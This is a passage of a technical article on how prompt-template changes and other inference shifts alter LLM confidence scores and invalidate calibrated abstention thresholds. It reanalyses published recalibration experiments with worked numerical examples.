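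The prompts also changed the models' answers. On the largest diagram, Qwen2.5-72B found 4% of the true links from the names alone and 62% with definitions and reasoning, but it also reported many more false ones. Confident errors also became more common. Among pairs with no causal path or reversed link between them, 9.5% received a wrong "yes" with a stated confidence of at least 80% when the prompt gave names alone, compared with 42.5% when it included examples and reasoning. The misreading of "No, 5%" cannot explain that increase, because the two meanings of the number are the same for a "yes".

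Answers that stay the same when the prompt changes are more likely to be right. Kumar and colleagues took the majority answer over the five prompts and used the share of prompts that agreed with it as a confidence score. For the larger models, this score's AUROC averaged 0.772, against 0.582 for the logits and 0.448 for stated confidence. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only six datasets the corrected p-value could not have been lower than 0.1875. This supports the suspicion about the filter in Xia and colleagues' score, since the questions it drops are disproportionately ones that models get wrong.

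### Which edits tend to matter

Xia and colleagues found little change and Kim and Kang found a large one, but the results are consistent because the two studies edited their prompts differently. All ten of Xia and colleagues' prompts already told the model to keep its answer short, whereas Kim and Kang's largest jump came from adding such an instruction to a bare question. Among Kim and Kang's prompts with that instruction, the AUROC stayed between 0.709 and 0.759, though the mean confidence still ranged from 0.562 to 0.732.

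Adding or removing an instruction about the form of the answer is therefore likely to change token confidence the most. Changing the output format or adding a request for a probability can still move token confidence by several points or more. Paraphrasing an existing instruction or moving the answer marker usually has a smaller effect. Stated confidence is most sensitive to changes in the request for the number, including what the number is supposed to refer to. Changes to worked examples or reasoning need the most caution because they can change the answers as well as the scores. None of the three studies varied examples or reasoning while holding the answers fixed, so it is still unknown how much these changes affect confidence when the answer stays the same.

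## Why can an old threshold become too cautious or unsafe?

An operator who keeps a threshold of 0.70 after a template change keeps the number, but the set of answers above it may be different. To see what determines the new risk, group the questions by confidence score. Write p(c) for the share of questions with score c, and e(c) for the share of those that the model gets wrong. The risk at a threshold t is the average of e over all scores at or above t, weighted by how common each score is:

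risk(t) = Σ_{c ≥ t} p(c) · e(c) / Σ_{c ≥ t} p(c)

The denominator is the participation. For continuous scores, integrals replace the sums.

A new template can change p, e or both. If only p changes, an answer with a score of 0.80 is as likely to be wrong as before, but such answers make up a larger or smaller share of those the system accepts. Salem and colleagues produced this kind of change by altering the mix of questions while keeping the template the same. They calibrated on equal parts easy, medium and hard questions, defining difficulty by the model's own confidence, and tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B's risk averaged 9.9%, compared with 7.0% when the mix stayed the same, and exceeded the 10% budget in 47% of the random splits, compared with 11%.

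If e changes, a score of 0.80 no longer corresponds to the same error rate. A template that changes the scores without changing the answers will usually change e as well as p, because the overall error rate, Σ p(c) · e(c), stays the same. For example, if low scores used to have high error rates and every answer now gets a lower score, some of those low scores must now have lower error rates.

### An example with 100 questions

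Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 13 wrong. Under the original template, 50 answers score 0.95 and 1 of them is wrong, 30 score 0.80 and 4 are wrong, and 20 score 0.50 and 8 are wrong. We treat these proportions as exact to leave sampling error aside. With a threshold of 0.70, the system gives the 80 answers that score above it. Five of those are wrong, so its risk is 6.25%, within the risk budget of 10%.

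The table compares three new templates. The model gives the same answers under all three, and only the scores differ. The last column shows the most answers any threshold can release within the budget.

| Template | Score (answers, errors) | Answered at 0.70 | Wrong | Risk | With a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 (50, 1); 0.80 (30, 4); 0.50 (20, 8) | 80 | 5 | 6.25% | 80 answered, 5 wrong |
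| Scores fall | 0.80 (50, 1); 0.60 (30, 4); 0.30 (20, 8) | 50 | 1 | 2% | 80 answered, 5 wrong |
| Scores rise | 0.99 (50, 1); 0.95 (30, 4); 0.75 (20, 8) | 100 | 13 | 13% | 80 answered, 5 wrong |
| Ranking damaged | 0.95 (35, 2); 0.80 (30, 10); 0.50 (35, 1) | 65 | 12 | 18.5% | 35 answered, 2 wrong |

When all the scores fall, the old threshold is too cautious. The system withholds 30 answers that the operator was willing to release, 26 of them correct. An operator who watched only the error rate would see it improve from 6.25% to 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 releases those 30 answers again.

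When all the scores rise, the old threshold becomes unsafe because the 20 doubtful answers now pass too. Raising the threshold to 0.85 excludes them again and restores the original result exactly.

Changing the threshold cannot repair the damaged ranking. The score values are the same as under the original template, but they belong to different answers, and most of the errors now score 0.80. A threshold of 0.90 lowers the risk to 5.7%, but participation drops from 80% to 35%. The system can release the 34 right answers at 0.50 only by also releasing the ten errors scored above them, and the risk at that threshold is 13%. Few real templates would give such low scores to so many right answers, but a template that turned some right answers into confident wrong ones would reduce participation in the same way.

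The formula separates the effects of p and e on the risk. If a score of 0.95 still meant a 2% chance of error and a score of 0.80 still meant 13.3%, the 65 accepted answers would contain 4.7 errors on average, for a risk of 7.2%. The change in p therefore accounts for about one percentage point of the rise from 6.25% to 18.5%, and the change in e accounts for about eleven.

Ranking changes can also help. If a new template moved more of the errors to the bottom of the confidence ranking, the answers released at the old threshold might have a lower risk of error than before, and a new threshold could release more answers within the same risk limit.

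### A level shift moves the system along the old curve

A level shift replaces every score c with h(c), where h is a strictly increasing function. If the threshold stays at t, the system accepts exactly the answers that a different threshold would have accepted on the old scores. The risk–participation curve stays the same, but the system moves to a different point on it. The operator can move it back by changing the threshold to h(t). *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) similarly argues that rescaling scores to improve their calibration does not change their order, so the system accepts the same answers at any given participation.

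The function has to be strictly increasing. If a new template gives a score of 1.00 to answers that used to score 0.80 and 0.95, no threshold can separate them.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a system's ranking with a perfect one, which places every right answer above every wrong one. A perfect ranking lets through no errors until participation exceeds the model's accuracy. The model in the example is 87% accurate, so a perfect ranking would let through no errors at 65% participation. The original ranking would let through about three, assuming the system accepted half of the middle band at random, and the damaged ranking lets through twelve. Rabanser and Papernot find that rescaling the scores does little to bring a ranking closer to the perfect one, because it rarely changes the order of the answers.

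Their measure compares systems at equal participation, so a level shift in scores changes neither it nor AUROC. In the example, the rise in scores more than doubles the risk at the old threshold, yet both measures would stay the same. AUROC measures only ranking, so an operator who approves a new template because its AUROC matches the old one's has not checked whether the old threshold still works.

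A level shift only moves the system along the old curve, so the worst case can be found from the old calibration data. If loosening the threshold never lowers the risk, the worst case is the error rate when the system answers everything. In Salem and colleagues' main experiment on ARC Challenge, that rate was 12.6% for Qwen3-4B, 17.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 22.3% for Gemma-3-4B. A model that gets fewer than 10% of all questions wrong could not exceed a 10% risk budget through a level shift alone.

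It takes less than a full rise to break the budget in the example. Suppose x of the 20 doubtful answers, which are wrong 40% of the time, climb above 0.70. The risk reaches 10% when

(5 + 0.4x) / (80 + x) = 0.10

which gives x = 10. Half of the bottom band is enough to use up the budget, and any more exceeds it. Calibration makes this side of the threshold the delicate one, because it picks the most permissive threshold that passes. The safety margin in the Clopper–Pearson bound leaves some room, but the margin allows for an unlucky sample of questions and takes no account of a new template.

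### Testing whether confidence simply fell

If participation drops after a template change, the obvious explanation is that the model has become less confident. That explanation has a consequence that an operator can test. Let C_i be the score of question i under the old template and C′_i its score under the new one. Suppose the answers are unchanged and no score has risen, so that C′_i ≤ C_i for every question. Any question that reaches the threshold now must have reached it before:

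{i : C′_i ≥ t} ⊆ {i : C_i ≥ t}

The accepted answers are a subset of the old ones, so every error among them was already there, and the number of accepted errors cannot rise. As a share of all questions, accepted errors equal participation times risk. This limits the new risk:

risk′ ≤ risk × participation / participation′

In the example, if a general loss of confidence had cut the accepted answers from 80 to 65, the risk could have risen to at most 5/65, or 7.7%. The damaged ranking produces a risk of 18.5%, so a general loss of confidence cannot be the cause. At least seven of its twelve accepted errors are new. If the answers are unchanged, these must be errors that the system used to withhold, but whose scores have since risen. If the answers also changed, some could be on questions that the model used to get right. Salem and colleagues report one case that a general loss of confidence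 also cannot explain, in which a reasoning template lowered participation but increased the accepted errors. They attribute it to more diffuse probabilities.

The proof does not depend on how the answers are ranked by confidence. If the ranking is also unchanged, the answers accepted under the new template are the most confident of those accepted under the old one, and the error rate among accepted answers does not rise as long as a stricter threshold never raises it. Without that condition, the error rate can rise even though the number of errors does not.

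The test requires labels under both templates, preferably for the same questions, because a small increase between different samples can be due to chance. An operator can rule out a simple loss of confidence if the test fails, but can't confirm one if it passes, because improvements on some questions can hide new errors on others.

The mean confidence score is a poor substitute for measuring risk. For example, the template that favoured the letter B lowered the confidence of one answer from 0.75 to 0.58 and raised that of another from 0.70 to 0.88. With a threshold of 0.72, the system gives only the first answer under the old template and only the second under the new one. It still answers one of the two questions, and the mean score barely moves, from 0.725 to 0.73. But if the first answer is right and the second wrong, the risk on these questions rises from zero to 100%.

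### What kind of distribution shift is this?

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of the inputs x and the target y between training and use. For problems in which x determines y, it distinguishes covariate shift, where the distribution of x changes but P(y | x) stays the same, from concept shift, where P(y | x) changes but the distribution of x does not.

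Which label fits a template change depends on what x and y stand for. If x is the question and y its correct answer, nothing has shifted, because the questions and their correct answers are the same as before. A monitor that compares incoming questions with the calibration questions will therefore not detect the change. Salem and colleagues' test with more hard questions was different because it changed the mix of questions but not the model's response to each one.

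If y instead records whether the model answers wrongly, a new template causes concept shift when it changes the answers and no shift when it changes only the scores. But a threshold acts on scores, so for abstention x should be the score. Then p(c) is the distribution of x and e(c) is the probability of an error given x, and a new template will often change both. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put cases where both change in a separate class, which they describe as rare and so hard that they consider it impossible to solve. Yet a level shift usually falls in that class, and a new threshold fully corrects it. How hard a shift is to correct depends on how p and e change together, which the class does not specify.

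Domain shift is a closer match. Storkey describes it in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) as a change in the system of measurement. Each observed input x is a function of an unobserved quantity x₀, so x = f(x₀). The function f changes between training and use, but the relation between x₀ and the target does not. A simple case is switching from metres to inches. Another is two cameras recording the same scene with different brightness curves, where software can estimate the correction by matching the two distributions of pixel values.

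The scores under two templates can be like readings from two instruments applied to the same questions, as long as the model's answers stay the same. If the new template also changes the answers, then both the instrument and what it measures have changed.

Some changes of instrument also lose information. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "measurement shift" for domain shifts that a system can overcome by recovering the features it used before, as when a hospital buys a different scanner. In other cases the old features no longer distinguish the classes well enough, as with two image collections in which "desk chair" refers to visibly different objects. A level shift resembles the scanner change, since the scores keep their order on a different scale. A ranking change that mixes right and wrong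 answers is more like the desk chair example, and moving the threshold cannot separate the answers again.

The term "prompt shift" can also mislead. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) studies requests that change over time as new users and topics arrive, and gives more weight to past requests that resemble the current one. The paper's theory assumes a fixed rule linking a request's features to the distribution of its risk score. If those features describe only the question, a new template changes the rule but leaves the features the same.

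### How much validity can a shift cost?

Conformal prediction has a general answer to this question. In split conformal prediction, the operator scores the correct answer to each calibration question and finds a cut-off that slightly more than a share 1 − α of those scores meet. For a new question, the operator returns every candidate answer whose score meets the cut-off. If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, the returned set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, which is called the coverage guarantee.

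Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage when the cases are not exchangeable. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For n calibration cases with equal weights,

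coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) · Σ_i d_TV(R, R^i)

Here R is the list of all the scores, with the test case last, and R^i is the same list with calibration case i and the test case swapped. If the swap barely changes the joint distribution, the guarantee weakens only slightly. The bound uses scores instead of the full data, which makes it tighter and suits a template change, where the questions stay the same.

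Suppose the calibration scores come from the old template and the test score from the new one, all scores are independent, and the two score distributions are a distance d apart. Barber and colleagues' result limits the loss of coverage to 2d − d². *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a tighter limit of d. The calibration data have already fixed the cut-off, so the new template can change the probability of meeting it by at most d. With d = 0.05, a 90% coverage guarantee falls to 85%.

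This result does not carry over directly to abstention, because coverage is the probability of one event over all questions, while risk is an error rate among only the questions that the system answers. A new template can change both the number of errors and the number of answers. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend Barber and colleagues' theorem to other losses, but only to those that never increase as the system becomes more cautious. That excludes the loss Angelopoulos uses for abstention, which rises when the system withholds a right answer. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, write the same loss as

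L = S · (E − α)

where S is 1 if the system answers and E is 1 if the answer is wrong.

A weaker bound is still available for a threshold that the operator has already fixed. Farinhas and colleagues prove as a lemma that changing the distribution moves the average of any bounded quantity by at most its range times d. The loss L has a range of 1, and its average equals participation × (risk − α). That average is at most zero under the old template if the old risk was within the budget, so it is at most d under the new one. Dividing by the new participation gives

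risk′ ≤ α + d / participation′

In this formula, d is the distance between the joint distributions of the score and the outcome (right or wrong). With α = 0.10 and d = 0.05, the limit is 16.25% at 80% participation and 35% at 20% participation, so the same distance gives a looser limit when the system is more selective. The limit applies whenever the old threshold was actually within budget, which calibration ensures with probability at least 1 − δ.

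In the 100-question example, the distance is a poor guide to how the risk changes. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in share over every combination of score and outcome. It is 0.73 both for the template that lowers all the scores, which reduces the risk to 2%, and for the one that raises them, which increases the risk to 13%. The template that damages the ranking has a distance of only 0.29 but the highest risk of the three, at 18.5%. The bound for that template allows a risk of up to 55%.

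Barber and colleagues also explain that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low. They give both a lower bound on coverage and a similar upper bound.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a tighter limit by replacing total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. But that result also concerns coverage, and its scores depend on the correct answers. Opoku and Banahene build their own bound on Barber and colleagues' theorem and describe it as showing how the penalty scales, not as a certificate that an operator can compute. For abstention, estimating d requires labelled answers from the new template, which an operator can use to measure the risk directly.

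## What happened when thresholds were moved to new templates and then recalibrated?

Salem and colleagues ran the most direct published test of a transferred threshold. They calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on ARC Challenge, a school science test, using a default template with a few worked examples. They then put the questions into two other templates, one that asks for reasoning steps and one in formal academic phrasing. They measured risk and participation under each new template, first with the old threshold and then with one recalibrated on labelled examples from that template. The risk budget was 10% and the failure probability 5%.

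| Model | Template | Risk, transferred | Risk, recalibrated | Participation, transferred | Participation, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Default | 7.3% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 20.3% | 6.7% | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Formal | 7.8% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Default | 7.7% | 7.7% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 4.3% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
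| Llama-3.1-8B | Formal | 9.9% | 7.4% | 81.2% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Default | 7.3% | 7.3% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Reasoning | 4.8% | 7.1% | 35.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Formal | 6.2% | 7.3% | 50.4% | 59.9% |

With the old threshold, the error rate clearly exceeded the limit in one of the six combinations of a model with a new template. Under the reasoning template, Qwen got 20.3% of its answers wrong, about twice the limit. Recalibration lowered its error rate to 6.7%, but Qwen then answered only 36.0% of the questions. The same template reduced the error rates of Llama and Gemma to 4.3% and 4.8%, so with the old threshold they abstained more often than the limit required. Recalibration raised the share of questions each of them answered by about 11 percentage points.

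The formal template seems harmless for Qwen, the one model whose results Salem and colleagues give in the main part of their paper, but Llama's results, in an appendix, are less reassuring. With the old threshold, Llama's participation rose from 72.9% to 81.2% and its average risk reached 9.9%. That average is just within the budget, but the risk varies from one calibration to another. Qwen had the same average risk in the test with more hard questions and exceeded the budget in almost half of the random splits. Llama may well have exceeded it about as often with the formal template.

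When the template changed from default to formal, the share of questions Gemma answered at the old threshold fell from 52.1% to 50.4%. With a new threshold, Gemma answered 59.9%, nearly eight points more than under the default template at the same risk, so an operator who kept the old threshold would have mistaken an improvement for a slight decline.

For Qwen under the formal template, the old and new thresholds gave identical results on both measures. This is surprising because the two thresholds were calibrated on different sets of scores. Salem and colleagues say only that recalibration had no effect.

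The recalibrated risks all lie between 6.7% and 7.8%, which reflects the calibration rule more than the templates. The rule requires the upper bound on the risk to be within the budget, so the observed error rate must be below the budget. If this experiment used 586 calibration questions, as the main experiment did, a threshold at which the model answers 87% of them passes with at most 39 errors in 509 answers (7.7%), and one at which it answers 36% passes with at most 13 errors in 211 (6.2%). Recalibration therefore brings the average risk to about the same level under any template for which a threshold passes, while a bad template lowers participation.

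### Lower confidence does not explain Qwen's errors

Salem and colleagues attribute Qwen's failure to higher entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability more evenly. They say the reasoning template lowers the model's confidence even when it is right, which makes the old threshold too permissive. But a general loss of confidence cannot increase the number of accepted errors unless the answers change too.

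Multiplying risk by participation shows that the number of wrong answers released increased. The table gives the number of right and wrong answers released per 100 questions asked, estimated from the reported averages.

| Model | Default | Reasoning, old threshold | Reasoning, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.6 right, 6.3 wrong | 53.7 right, 13.7 wrong | 33.6 right, 2.4 wrong |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 right, 5.6 wrong | 50.2 right, 2.3 wrong | 59.2 right, 4.8 wrong |
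| Gemma-3-4B | 48.3 right, 3.8 wrong | 33.7 right, 1.7 wrong | 42.7 right, 3.3 wrong |

Under the reasoning template, Qwen answered about 20 fewer questions out of 100 than under the default template but released more than twice as many errors, 13.7 per 100 questions. At least seven of those errors must be ones that were not released under the default template. Some may be wrong answers that the threshold used to withhold, but Qwen gave only 12.6 wrong answers per 100 questions under the default template, including those withheld. Qwen therefore probably got some questions wrong under the reasoning template that it had got right before.

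Qwen's accuracy may have fallen by much more than the minimum this comparison implies. The withheld answers should have been wrong at least as often as the released ones, unless higher confidence had come to indicate a greater chance of error. If they were wrong at least as often, then at least 20% of all Qwen's answers under the reasoning template were wrong.

These inferences are approximate, partly because the product of two averages can differ from the average of the products. In the main experiment, Qwen's risk and participation had standard deviations of 2.1 and 4.1 percentage points across splits, which limits the discrepancy to about 0.1 errors per 100 questions. The discrepancy could be larger for the transferred threshold, whose results may have varied more. The inferences also use the 12.6% from the main experiment, where Qwen's results under the default template differ slightly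 from those in the template experiment.

The entropy explanation also fits poorly with how the score works. Salem and colleagues write that the model spreads probability over several reasoning steps before it commits to an answer. But probability given to words other than the answer options cancels out of their score, so confidence falls only if the remaining probability is split more evenly among the options.

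Whatever the cause, resetting the threshold solved only part of the problem. With the stricter threshold, Qwen withheld about 31 more answers per 100 questions, 11 of them wrong and 20 right. It then gave 34 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 81 under the default template at a similar risk. If the template change had caused only a level shift, a new threshold would have brought participation back to about 87%.

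### Reasoning did not clearly help Llama and Gemma

With reasoning, the number of right answers released at the old threshold fell from about 67 to 50 per 100 questions for Llama and from 48 to 34 for Gemma. This does not fit the explanation Salem and colleagues propose for these two models, which is that reasoning moves probability towards the correct option and improves accuracy, leaving the old threshold too cautious. If the models had become more confident in right answers, more of those answers should have passed the threshold.

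Recalibration did not fully close these gaps. With new thresholds, Llama answered 64.0% of the questions, compared with 72.9% under the default template, and Gemma answered 46.0%, compared with 52.1%. Risk was 0.2 points lower for both models, but adjusting for that would raise the share of questions answered by only about one point. If accuracy had improved and the scores had ranked the answers as well as before, both models should have answered more questions than under the default template.

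Accuracy could still have risen if the scores also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Salem and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the reasoning template, so their averages cannot rule this out. A simpler explanation is that the template lowered most of the scores and made the ranking slightly worse. The lower scores would explain why the old threshold was too cautious, and the worse ranking would explain why participation stayed below its original level after recalibration.

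Salem and colleagues conclude that the direction of the transfer error depends on whether the new prompt improves or degrades the model's confidence. This is true of a level shift, but they reverse the two directions, so an operator who followed their explanation would worry about the wrong templates.

### Missing details

Salem and colleagues say that recalibration restores the guarantee, but their evidence is that the average risk returned to about 7%. They report no violation rates or standard deviations for the template experiment. When the template stayed the same, average risks of that size occurred alongside violations in about one split in ten.

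With a chain-of-thought template, results may also depend on when the system reads the option probabilities. If it reads them before the model has reasoned, as probably happened with the logit scores in Kumar and colleagues' study, the small probabilities left for the option letters may poorly predict the model's eventual answer. Accuracy and ranking could then suffer even if the reasoning was sound.

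If the system reads the probabilities after the reasoning, the preceding text may already name an option. The model may then give that option's letter a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Many wrong answers would then pass almost any threshold, which would also fit Qwen's results. Salem and colleagues note that their score needs no computation beyond the forward pass (a single run of the text through the model). This suggests that the system reads the probabilities before any reasoning, but does not confirm it.

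The paper describes each template in only a few words, and the code is due for release once the paper is accepted for publication, so it is unclear whether the reasoning and formal templates kept the worked examples from the default one. If they did not, the experiment changed the examples and the instructions together, and either change could have caused the shift.

Gemma's result under the default template is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. It answered 52.1% of the questions in this experiment but 29.4% in the main one, with the same benchmark, budget and failure probability. The two experiments differed by only 2.0 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. Salem and colleagues say they reran all their resampling experiments with 500 random splits. If they included this one, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 23 points, so something else about the setup must have differed.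 It is therefore safer to compare rows within the template experiment than to compare them with the main experiment, although all the Gemma rows call for some caution.

### A later test with milder changes

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. In the closest later work, *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B to choose from numbered lists of options. They calibrated thresholds on ordinary questions from four tasks, including ARC Challenge, with a risk budget of 10% and a failure probability of 10%. They then kept the thresholds and rotated the options, paraphrased them or added a wrong option that nearly duplicated another. Risk stayed between 2.6% and 8.8%.

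This result is encouraging for small edits, but the test was easier than the one with the reasoning template. The instructions and the marker "Best answer: [" at the start of the model's reply stayed the same. The larger model gets 10% to 11% of the altered questions wrong when it answers all of them, so its risk was unlikely to exceed the budget by much. The smaller model gets 22% to 31% wrong, which makes it a harder test. Each alteration used 153 to 204 questions, and the results come from a single training run.

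Saeed and colleagues also used a confidence score that combines several signals, such as the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. They compared a similar combined score with the highest option probability, the score Salem and colleagues used. Across nine altered test sets and three training runs, the smaller model's risk exceeded the budget in 5 of 27 tests with the combined score and in 15 with the highest option probability. For the larger model, the counts were 3 and 5. Most of these test sets involved new tasks or a new mix of correct answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prompt edits, but it suggests that the good result with altered option lists might not hold for a threshold on the highest option probability.

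### Changing the scores without changing the template

Changing how a model is run can also make an old threshold unreliable, even when the prompt stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied temperature and quantization in eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, combining four temperatures with three levels of precision. Temperature divides the model's logits before they are turned into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. Quantization stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory.

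One study measured how often conformal prediction sets contained the right answer, with a target of 90%. It tested models on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark with up to ten options per question, at a temperature of 0.5 and the lowest precision. When calibrated under the same settings, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When calibrated under the other eleven combinations of settings, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% with the worst combination for each model.

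Temperature accounts for much of this drop. At a temperature of 0.5, a right answer that is not the model's most probable option gets a probability close to zero. Such answers keep more of the probability at a higher temperature, so a threshold chosen there excludes many of them at 0.5. Changing the temperature never changes which option is most probable, so the model's answer to each question stays the same.

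As with the reasoning template, the effect depended on the model and the questions. On DBpedia, where models sort short texts into 14 categories, sets built with mismatched calibration contained the right answer between 79.5% and 94.6% of the time on average, depending on the model, so some did so more often than intended. On MobileActions, a benchmark of commands for phone functions, the averages stayed within a few points of the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicted how bad a mismatch would be. Their experiment concerns prediction sets, so the percentages do not translate into risk among answered questions. But it covers more models and benchmarks than the template experiment, and it shows that the same change can make a threshold too strict for one model and too lenient for another.

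Text that other AI systems add to the prompt can do similar damage. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes models that are calibrated while answering alone and then deployed in a group, where each model reads the others' answers. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, the model often abandoned its own correct one. The study also tested a published rule that either acts on an answer or sends the question for review, using a threshold calibrated on models answering alone. Among questions where the group had changed the model's answer, the rule acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time when it pooled several models' predictions and 71% of the time when it used only Qwen2.5-32B's.

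The added text was designed to mislead, so these figures cannot be used to estimate the risk from an ordinary new template. They do show that text around an unchanged question can change a model's answer to a wrong one with enough confidence to pass the old threshold. If the estimate of Qwen's accepted errors is right, something similar must have happened to it under the reasoning template.

### Moving thresholds between data sources

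Two 2026 studies tested thresholds for long answers, which contain many separate claims, and reached different conclusions about how well a threshold transfers. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built a system that replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, such as a person's year of birth instead of the full date, and drops a claim if no version reaches the threshold. For each calibration claim, they found the lowest threshold at which the system's version was correct. They then chose a threshold high enough for a share 1 − α of those claims.

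Goren and colleagues calibrated on LongFact, a set of open questions in 38 subject areas, and applied the threshold to FactScore, which asks for biographies. They report that risk stayed "broadly aligned" with its targets, especially when the targets were low, though less closely than on new LongFact questions. They present the result as a graph, without a table, and average it over five models, so one model could have been over its target and another under it without either showing in the average.

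Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied systems that give a model reference material to answer from. Their filter removes any claim whose score is below a threshold. The aim is for at least, say, 90% of answers to contain only true claims. They calibrated the threshold either on 50 examples that GPT-4 had written and people had labelled, or on 50 queries answered by the model they would deploy. They tested the thresholds on FactScore, competition mathematics problems and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

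With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, particularly when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on mathematics. Some scores that use a small separate model to check claims against the reference text seemed to avoid this drop, but they did so by removing many true claims. These scores also worked less well when Chen and colleagues switched from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.2-3B.

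Small samples may explain part of the problem. With 50 calibration cases and a 95% target, the method uses the second-highest of the 50 candidate thresholds, so one or two unusual cases can change the threshold considerably. But both conditions used 50 cases, so sample size does not explain why the GPT-4 examples did worse. The labels may have contributed, since people checked the GPT-4 claims while GPT-5-nano labelled the others.

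The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with what each one changed. Goren and colleagues changed the questions but kept the same model and the same way of asking for its confidence. Chen and colleagues changed the model that wrote the claims, which could also change how a claim's score relates to its truth. Their filter also has a harder task, because one false claim makes the whole answer a failure, whereas Goren and colleagues limit the share of false claims. A new template is more like a change of model than a change of questions, since it alters how the system produces its answers and scores.

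A threshold may not remain usable even when only the questions change. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama's threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge, the model answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% after calibration on ARC Challenge. Qwen and Gemma answered none. Neither had passed calibration on MMLU-Pro, so there was no usable threshold to move, although Salem and colleagues attribute the result to a threshold that was too conservative.

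The direction of the move can also matter. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), researchers fitted a confidence correction on one set of factual questions and applied it to another. They scored the system by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, and the result depended on which set they used for fitting. When they fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, the system answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than a system that never answers.

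## What does recalibration restore, and what does it cost?

"Recalibration" can mean choosing a new threshold from labelled examples, as Salem and colleagues did after each template change. It can also mean refitting a map from confidence scores to estimated probabilities of being right, such as the Platt and isotonic curves that Kim and Kang moved between prompts without success. Only choosing a threshold sets a limit on the risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats the two as distinct steps and separates both from learning a more informative score.

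### A new probability map does not set the threshold

A strictly increasing map keeps the scores in the same order, as a level shift does, so it leaves the risk–participation curve unchanged. Platt scaling is such a map whenever its fitted slope is positive.

If an operator with a 10% risk budget refits the map and answers whenever the estimated probability is at least 0.90, instead of choosing a threshold, the system may withhold more answers than necessary. This cut-off requires an error rate of 10% or less at every score, whereas the budget applies to the average over all the answers released. Under the original template in the 100-question example, a perfect map would turn the scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 into 0.98, 0.87 and 0.60. The cut-off would then release only the 50 answers in the top group, at a risk of 2%, although 80 could be released within the budget. A real map is also estimated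 from a limited sample, and the cut-off, unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound, includes no allowance for an unlucky draw.

An isotonic curve never falls, but it can have flat stretches, where answers with different raw scores become tied. Rabanser and Papernot write that isotonic regression and histogram binning (which gives every score in a range the same value) leave the set of accepted answers unchanged. They later advise against histogram binning because it leaves the choice among tied answers to chance. The same objection applies to the flat stretches of an isotonic curve. An operator can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on the raw scores and using the calibration map only to show people a probability.

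Temperature scaling is different because it acts on the logits of all the options. With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits, so changing the temperature T doesn't change how questions rank by confidence. With three or more options, the ranking can change. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of two questions with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1, the first question has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3, the second does, 0.428 against 0.411.

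Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two questions swap order only at isolated temperatures. But a move from T = 1 to T = 3 reorders every pair whose crossing point lies in between, which weakens the argument. Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, are better evidence. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of three image networks and left the quality of their rankings almost unchanged.

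After refitting a temperature, an operator should choose the threshold again on the rescaled scores. Fitting the temperature also requires its own labelled examples, separate from those used to choose the threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that a learned transformation of the scores preserves the conformal risk control guarantee if it is fitted on data separate from the calibration set. The proof does not cover cases where the two sets overlap.

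### Lost accuracy and lost ranking stay lost

A new threshold brings the risk back within the allowed limit but doesn't change the model's answers or their order by confidence. Unless the template change caused only a level shift, the operator now has a different risk–participation curve, which may be much worse.

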